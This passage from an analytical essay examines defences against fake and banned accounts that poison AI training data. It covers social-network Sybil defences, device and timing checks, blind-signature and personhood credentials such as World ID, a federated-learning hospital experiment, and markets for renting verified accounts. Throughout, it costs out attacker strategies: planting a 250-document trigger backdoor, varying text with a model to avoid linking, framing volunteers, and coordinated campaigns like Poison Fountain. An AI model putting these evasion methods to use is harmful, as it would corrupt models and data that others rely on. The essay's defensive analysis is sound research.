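All these limits depend on friendships being hard to fake. Yu and colleagues used "link" to mean a relationship like that between coworkers or relatives, who trust each other not to create fakes and agree on a shared password, for instance by phone. Online friendships are much easier to get. On Renren, a Chinese social network, researchers found many fake accounts with few links to each other but many to honest users. There were fewer fakes than links to honest users, so a limit of ten fakes per link would have excluded none of them.

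The methods also assume that honest people form one well-connected group. The SybilLimit team found support for this in three large networks, including the blogging site LiveJournal. But Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) showed in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* that SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods all work by finding the community around a trusted user and treating people outside it as less trustworthy. To test what happens when honest people belong to separate communities, they took a network of 512 honest users and gradually rearranged its links, keeping the total number constant, until only five joined its two halves. They then attached 256 fake users by 40 links. As the halves separated, all four methods became little better than chance at telling fake users from honest ones.

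Eight real networks showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.81 between how strongly a network was divided into communities and how accurately the methods worked. Viswanath and colleagues also found that an operator who chose which honest users to befriend could do better than one who befriended people at random. Networks based on close, real-world relationships also tend to have communities that are poorly connected to each other, so a project may have to choose between links that are hard to fake and a network on which the methods work.

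Open data projects often have no social network to analyse. Common Voice's speakers don't list their friends, and someone who records only eight sentences is unlikely to be willing to do so. If Common Voice did build such a network around its English speakers, the Kabardian speakers would probably form a small group with few links to the rest, much like a group of fake accounts.

### Devices, addresses and timing

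Accounts leave technical traces that a project can compare without asking contributors for anything. Two accounts may use the same device or internet address, or be active in the same short periods. These comparisons work well against careless operators. If heron7's operator opened plover3 on the same laptop an hour after her ban, a project that kept such records could connect the two.

Address checks work less well against an operator who expects them. Yu and colleagues noted that spammers had taken over unused blocks of internet addresses, and that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) are made up of ordinary people's machines in many places. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, concluded that address checks are useless against an operator with a botnet. Another proposed defence was to estimate each account's position on the internet from how long its messages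 took to arrive, but according to Yu's team, an operator with machines in a few tens of places could fake any position.

A project could require expensive hardware, as Google's system does by accepting only genuine phones. Mohaisen and Kim accept that this may limit an attacker who wants as many identities as possible, but not one who needs only a few, which is usually all a backdoor attacker needs.

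Recognising people who return after a ban is harder than linking accounts that are active together, because comparing each newcomer with a long list of banned accounts produces many false matches. Suppose a project has banned 10,000 accounts, and its test wrongly matches two unrelated accounts once in 100,000 comparisons. About 9.5 per cent of honest newcomers would still match somebody on the list. If ten of the next 1,000 newcomers were returning operators and the test flagged nine of them, it would also flag about 94 honest people, so fewer than one match in ten would be correct.

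If the project also required a match on an unrelated trace that falsely matches once in 100 comparisons, it would accuse about one honest person instead of 94, though it might miss more of the operators. But traces are seldom unrelated. For example, two sisters who share a laptop also share an internet address and probably contribute at similar times of day. Deleting old records would also reduce false matches, but patient operators could return once their records had expired.

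### What it costs to look different

All these methods assume that the operator finds it harder to make accounts look different than to create them, which is no longer a safe assumption for written text. Lee and Kim used about 48 hours of graphics-card time to generate the passages for their main collection, and kept 2,982 groups of six. That is around ten seconds per passage kept, or half a cent at $2 an hour for the card. If an account submits ten such passages, giving each its own wording costs about 5 cents, so recognising copied wording would raise the cost of replacing a ten-cent account only to 15 cents. The passages came from a model with just 8 billion parameters, and current models should vary tone and style at least as well.

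Some other kinds of variety are harder to fake than others. A Common Voice speaker who returned after a ban would once have been easy to recognise by voice, but an operator can now generate a new voice for each account. A separate phone for each account still costs money, unless the operator rents hijacked ones. Friendships between colleagues or relatives are probably the hardest to produce in quantity, because they involve people who have met. An operator could use a language model to keep up thousands of online acquaintances, so links of that kind are even weaker evidence than they were on Renren.

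The hardest feature for an attacker to vary is the one that makes the attack work. Opposite noise defeated FoolsGold only when it was added to parameters that the attack didn't use. Fake accounts that hid their common direction had to send so much harmless noise that the attacker needed ten times as many accounts. Similarly, an operator can give 250 documents different styles and subjects, but each must contain the trigger. Searching for the trigger can therefore link the accounts that sent it, even if they were never active at the same time. This requires first catching one poisoned item and recognising which part of it is the trigger.

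That approach can't help when each account behaves legitimately, as in Fleisig and colleagues' honest-vote attack on chatbot rankings. The accounts in that attack would have shared a preference for Hungarian prompts, but so would a class of Hungarian students, so the preference by itself wouldn't show that one operator ran the accounts.

### Honest people who look alike

Honest contributors often resemble each other. Families share devices, classes do an exercise at the same time, and people who ask the same chatbot for help use similar phrases. The 26 people in their fifties who recorded much of the Kabardian speech collection may well have been friends or colleagues recruited together, but their similar ages and activity could make them look like one operator's accounts.

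Small error rates add up quickly when a project compares every contributor with every other. At the middle setting in Lee and Kim's test, the filter wrongly matched 1.8 per cent of legitimate pairs. If such errors were independent, a contributor whose passage was compared with 20 others on the same topic would have a 30 per cent chance of being wrongly matched with at least one. At the loosest setting, the chance would be 92 per cent.

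Merging matched accounts into groups makes this worse. If A matches B and B matches C, a simple program will assign all three to one operator, although A and C look nothing alike. If 100 honest people wrote on one topic and 1.8 per cent of pairs matched falsely, each person would match about 1.8 others on average. If those matches fell at random, roughly 70 of the 100 people would end up in one group. A project that banned whole groups could then lose most of its honest contributors on that topic after one bad item. It would be safer to require each account in a group to match most of the others.

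An attacker can also use linking against honest people. An operator who copies a productive volunteer's style and sentences, then submits obviously poisoned data, may get the volunteer banned along with the ten-cent account used for the attack. SybilWall's signatures don't prevent this, because they stop attackers from altering someone's past record but not from imitating it.

The harm from a wrong match depends on what the project does next. FoolsGold reduces participants' influence only while they look alike, and it doesn't ban anybody. A labelling project could similarly give a suspected group one shared vote. A wrongly matched family of five would lose four fifths of its influence on the labels but keep its accounts and earlier work. An operator with 50 accounts would lose 98 per cent of her influence. To guard against attacks that need only a few poisoned items, the project could limit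 how many unchecked items it accepts from the whole group, and have a person review the rest before training.

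## Limiting each person to one credential

Comparing accounts to work out who runs them produces false matches, and careful operators leave few similarities between their accounts. A project could skip the comparison if every contributor could prove that they held only one account. A passport number would come close to proving this, but it would also reveal who the contributor is. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been designing credentials that let people prove a single fact about themselves without giving their names.

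### A pseudonym that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick proposed a credential of this kind to make newcomer dues unnecessary. An intermediary issues each person at most one *once-in-a-lifetime identifier* per "arena", which could be one website or a group of related ones. People may still join under ordinary names, but the other members distrust anybody who does, so in the model everyone chooses the lifetime identifier. Members can then trust newcomers, because a banned member can't return under a new identifier. As a result, players always cooperate except by mistake, without the waste that dues cause. Unlike entry fees, the scheme also works when some players are much richer than others.

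An intermediary that knew which identifier belonged to whom could expose everybody. Friedman and Resnick therefore used a *blind signature*, which lets someone sign a message without seeing it. They compared it to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature comes through onto the letter inside. In the road sign project, it would work like this:

1. A newcomer's computer creates a pair of keys. The public key will serve as her pseudonym, and the private key lets her sign messages under it.
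2. She hides the public key by multiplying it by a secret random factor. She sends the result to the intermediary, and signs the request with a key tied to her real identity.
3. The intermediary checks its list of people who already have an identifier for this project. If she isn't on it, the intermediary adds her and signs the hidden key.
4. She removes the random factor, which leaves a valid signature on the public key itself.
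5. She shows the signed key to the project, and signs her labels with the matching private key.

In the usual version, the intermediary publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All results are remainders after division by *N*, and *d* is chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. If the pseudonym is *m* and the random factor *r*, the newcomer sends *m* × *r*^*e*. The intermediary raises this to the power *d*, which gives

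(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r*

She divides by *r* and is left with *m*^*d*, a signature on a pseudonym that the intermediary never saw. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but with the toy values *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, she sends 7 and gets back 28, which she halves to get 14. Anybody can confirm the signature by checking that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

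Suppose the project now bans heron7. The operator asks for another identifier, and the intermediary refuses because her name is on its list. The ban works even though the project doesn't know her name and the intermediary doesn't know that she was heron7 or that the project has banned anyone.

The intermediary can still guess which pseudonym is hers if she requests an identifier at noon and a new pseudonym joins the project five minutes later, so users should wait a random time before using a new identifier. If all speech and labelling projects formed one arena, a ban from one project could apply to all of them, but anyone could also connect everything a person had contributed across them. Friedman and Resnick expected people to want narrow arenas for sensitive subjects.

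### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) updated this idea for an internet on which software can pass for a person. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential from that issuer. The holder can use it with many services, and neither the services nor the issuer can trace that use, even if they pool their records. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest system of this kind. The authors say they don't endorse any particular system.

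In one proposed design, the issuer keeps a public list with one key for each person enrolled. To join a service, the holder uses a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that they have the private key for one of the keys on the list, without revealing anything else. The holder's device also combines the credential with the service's name to compute a number called a nullifier. A person's nullifier is always the same at a given service, so the service can recognise someone it has banned. Their nullifier at another service is different, and nobody can tell that the two belong to the same person.

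The cryptography protects the limit of one credential per person only if the issuer enforces it at enrolment. Douceur concluded that such a limit needs an authority, and here the issuer is that authority. The issuer has three main ways to check that someone hasn't enrolled before.

**Government documents.** An issuer can give one credential to each holder of a passport or tax number. The issuer records that the number has been used, but not which credential it produced. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of a document. British Columbia was issuing a similar credential in 2024. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues.

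**Biometrics.** An issuer can measure a person's iris, palm or fingerprint and compare it with those of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone can take part, but they have to trust the measuring device. An issuer can publish the device's design, as World has done, but that doesn't prove that a particular device follows it.

**Meetings and vouching.** Pseudonym parties are gatherings held at the same time in different places, where each person present receives one credential. They meet Douceur's condition that a test must cover everybody at once, because a person can't be in two places at the same time. They require no documents or scans, but they exclude anyone who can't attend. People who already have credentials can instead vouch for others. Vouching is fairly good evidence that a person exists, but someone with two separate circles of friends may get two credentials.

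A small local collection could use in-person meetings more easily than a worldwide one. One well-attended event might reach a good share of Common Voice's Kabardian speakers, though not those living abroad.

### How widely people use World ID

World ID relies mainly on biometrics. Birchall's *How to save the internet* (2026) reports that a sphere called the Orb photographs a person's irises and face and turns the iris pattern into a 12,800-digit code, which an app on the person's phone stores. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* reports that the network had over 39 million users, of whom Orbs had verified just over 18 million. The verified total is three times the 6 million sign-ups that World announced in July 2024, but still only about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. The company wants to reach a billion.

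Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign have adopted parts of the system. But Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the system's owner, Tools for Humanity, has laid off staff and plans to shrink its operations in most countries. The company will concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and will charge the services that check credentials, not the people who hold them. A volunteer project might therefore have to pay to verify contributors who give it eight sentences each.

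World also offers weaker proofs for people who can't get to an Orb. Zonebourse's *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA* describes a middle level based on the chip in an official document and an entry level based on a selfie. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but the highest level still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A project that accepts all three levels is only as well protected as the weakest one. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could fake selfie checks.

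Other systems were far smaller when Adler's team counted them. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. Idena, whose members all solve puzzles during the same two minutes, had several thousand.

### Admitting only licensed hospitals

Identity checks are easier when the participants are organisations that a public authority already licenses. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tests such a check on hospitals that jointly train a model without sharing patient records. An issuer, such as a licensing board, examines each hospital and signs a credential for it. In every training round, the hospital records a digital fingerprint of its model update on a blockchain. A program on the blockchain rejects fingerprints from anyone without a credential, and the server combines only the updates whose fingerprints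 were accepted.

The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions from one American database among ten simulated hospitals, and trained a small model to predict which patients had died in hospital. Between 2 and 15 fake hospitals joined from the tenth of 50 rounds. Some fakes sent identical random numbers, some sent varied ones, and some trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

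| Defence | Ten fakes sending identical noise | Ten fakes with reversed outcomes | No fakes, but the two largest real hospitals reverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all updates | 0.500 | 0.186 | – |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.892 | – |
| Identity check, then average | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.411 |
| Identity check, then median | 0.893 | – | 0.893 |

A dash means the researchers reported no such test. The median worked well while the fakes were a minority and failed once they made up half the participants. FoolsGold stopped fakes that resembled each other, but five fakes sending varied noise lowered its score to 0.464, because the honest hospitals looked more alike than the fakes did. The identity check gave almost the same result however many fakes there were and whatever they sent.

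That last result was certain in advance, because the fakes had no credentials and the software was built to reject anyone without one. It rejected all 15,785 of their attempts to take part. The experiment is more useful for showing how badly the other defences do against a majority of fakes, and how little the identity check does about a licensed hospital that misbehaves. When only the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, two of three runs barely changed, but the third fell to 0.480. Taking the median of the admitted updates prevented this, since one or two hospitals out of ten are a minority.

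Tertulino and colleagues left several threats out of their security model: dishonest hospitals with valid credentials, an issuer that is corrupt or has lost control of its signing key, attempts to infer patient data from the updates, and attacks that flood the blockchain with requests. They did run the insider test above, but only with crude attacks and not with a backdoor, which the median might let through. The check added about 1 per cent to training time on a local machine. If the hospitals all trust one organisation to run the server, ordinary security certificates can give them the same protection against fakes without a blockchain.

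### Renting somebody else's identity

If each person can hold only one credential, a banned operator can't create another identity herself. She has to borrow, rent or steal somebody else's, then do any work needed to earn the project's trust. Friedman and Resnick saw this risk in 2001 but expected most people to be very reluctant to lend out their true identity.

Many people are willing to rent out an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at companies that pay people to produce and check AI training data, including Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake versions of such accounts, about 40 of which were removed for breaking Facebook's rules. The companies forbid resale, and internal records show that one of them, Scale AI, has fought such fraud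 and restricted users from some countries.

Most buyers presumably want the wages and have no interest in poisoning data. But an attacker can use the same market to buy an account that has already passed its identity check, perhaps one with a good work record. Some sellers are scammers, so the attacker risks being cheated like any other buyer.

Stricter checks at sign-up don't end this trade, as the market for driver accounts shows. Most ride and delivery companies require a valid identity document or driving licence, insurance and a background check, according to Fortune (2025). Even so, Duffy reports in *Facebook black market groups offer rideshare and delivery driver accounts for sale* that people discussed buying, selling and renting such accounts in 80 Facebook groups, one of which had more than 22,000 members. A sign-up check establishes who opened the account, but the company has to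 keep checking to know who is using it.

None of these reports gives a typical price for renting a credential. The nearest figure is the $3 or so that brokers paid in Indonesia for each completed Claude account. The backdoor attacker in the entry-fee example needed 250 accounts, so renting that many people's credentials at this price would cost about $750, far less than the $10,000 the backdoor was worth.

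The price of a credential may well rise with demand, because each person can sell only one per project, whereas one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of websites. Sellers will also ask for more if a ban would hurt them. But personhood credentials are private, so a ban at one service doesn't follow the holder to any other, and someone who never meant to label road signs loses nothing by renting out their account on a project that does. A single arena covering many services would make people more careful with their credentials, but it would also let those services link a person's activity across them.

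The price of a replacement credential also doesn't matter to an attacker who never needs one. The operator of heron7 could have planted the backdoor with her own credential alone, so a limit of one account per person has to come with a limit on how much each account can contribute before someone checks it. She could also have four accounts for free if her husband and parents lent her their credentials.

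### Lost credentials, expiry and several issuers

People lose phones, so an issuer needs a way to restore their credentials. If it has kept no record of which credential belongs to whom, it can't cancel the old one, and must either turn the person away or issue a second credential while the first still works. An operator can exploit the second policy by claiming to have lost her phone after every ban. Adler and colleagues recognise that easy replacement weakens the limit of one credential per person. They suggest backup codes, security questions or hardware tokens, or an encrypted record linking people to credentials. The record makes cancelling easier but gives the issuer more information to protect.

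Cancelling the old credential doesn't preserve a ban, though. The project recognises a banned person by the nullifier, which depends on a secret in the credential. If the replacement contains a new secret, the nullifier changes and the person looks like a newcomer. The issuer could reissue the same secret, but it would have to keep a copy, which would let it work out the person's pseudonym at every service.

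Expiry dates create a similar conflict. Adler's team recommends either short expiry or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential, so that a stolen or rented one soon stops working. A renter would have to go back to the seller for each renewal or check. But if each renewal produces a new nullifier, bans expire along with the credentials. With monthly renewal, a single operator could start over twelve times a year without renting anyone else's credential.

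The limit of one credential per person also applies to each issuer separately. If a project accepts five issuers, heron7's operator can open five accounts in her own name, and the attacker who needed 250 people needs only 50. Adler and colleagues accept this because they want people to have a choice of issuers. They argue that a small fixed number of credentials per person still prevents large-scale deception. Such a limit does stop an attacker from outvoting everyone else in a large project, but it is much less effective against planting a backdoor.

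Issuers could compare their lists to find people who had enrolled twice, but some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another. A project could instead accept only one issuer, but that would exclude everybody who doesn't trust it.

### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer's power

When Altman announced World, the whistleblower Edward Snowden responded, "Don't catalogue eyeballs." Tools for Humanity replies that the Orb takes a photograph, sends the encrypted data to the user's own phone and then deletes it, and that outsiders can inspect much of its software. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, Kenya and Brazil, have objected to the system. Adler and colleagues answer the broader privacy objection by arguing that websites overrun by fake accounts may otherwise start demanding identity documents from everyone, which would expose people far more than an anonymous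 credential does.

A credential can't hide what a contribution reveals. A Common Voice speaker could enrol without giving a name, but friends would still recognise the voice. The credential would also link all of that speaker's recordings, including those made on different devices. Volunteers can now keep recordings from different devices unlinked by not logging in.

Exclusion is a greater worry for projects that depend on small or poor communities, because the people least likely to have documents or live near an Orb may be the ones whose speech is hardest to collect. Adler's team suggests making credentials optional for basic services, and also argues that credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people without an official digital identity use online services. A data project could let people contribute without a credential but have someone check all of their items, reserving lighter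 checks for people with one. Friedman and Resnick's players treat ordinary names in a similar way. The queue for full checks would be shorter than if it included everyone.

The objection about power is harder to answer, because an issuer decides who counts as a person for every service that relies on it. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and a project would have trouble noticing, since the system is designed to stop it from learning who the holders are. Adler and colleagues propose audits, open software and competing issuers. Audits help only if the auditor can compare credentials with real people, which requires some of the records that the issuer shouldn't keep, to protect privacy. Competing issuers give people an alternative, but one person could again get several credentials.

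Friedman and Resnick instead accepted a monopoly issuer for each arena, because rival issuers would have to share their lists. They suggested auctioning the position on the condition that the winner charge a fixed price and submit to regular audits. A monopoly might suit a single data project, which could choose its own issuer and replace a bad one. It would be much riskier for a credential that people also needed for banking or work.

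### Many real people acting together

Even a perfect credential only establishes that 25 accounts belong to 25 people. If those people agree to submit ten poisoned items each, they can place the 250-item backdoor without faking an identity or renting anything. Banning all 25 afterwards takes away nothing they wanted to keep. If 250 people submit one item each, no account has a record that the project could use to judge it.

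Opponents of AI are already organising in public. Poison Fountain, a campaign that started in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers poisoned text, much of it program code with subtle errors. Communities on Reddit encourage similar efforts. Each participant can be a separate, real person with their own website or account. Credentials would not affect the web part of the campaign anyway, because crawlers collect pages without checking who owns them.

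No one has published a measurement of how much of these campaigns' text has entered a training set, or of any change it has caused in a trained model. Experiments on poisoning don't show whether the campaigns work either. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked because they all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas a large collection of unrelated coding errors has no common trigger. Making a model worse in general probably requires poisoning a share of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents. Even 0.1 per cent of a training set the size of Covenant-72B's would mean about 5,500 short documents from each of 1,000 websites, all of which would have to pass the developer's filters.

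A public campaign also helps developers defend themselves, because they can collect the poisoned text as easily as any supporter can and remove pages that resemble it. They don't need to know who runs the websites, although supporters can make the filtering harder by rewording the text. A small group that chose its trigger in private would give developers no sample to work from, and 25 people can keep a secret more easily than thousands can.

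Ratings raise a different difficulty, because people who vote together may be sincere. If a thousand users all mark down answers that favour a particular company, they may be following instructions or may dislike the company. Limiting each person to one vote stops anyone from counting twice, but it doesn't make the voters representative of everyone who uses the chatbot. A developer can reduce an organised group's influence by asking a random sample of users for ratings instead of accepting every rating submitted, because the group then can't increase its share by having many members volunteer ratings.
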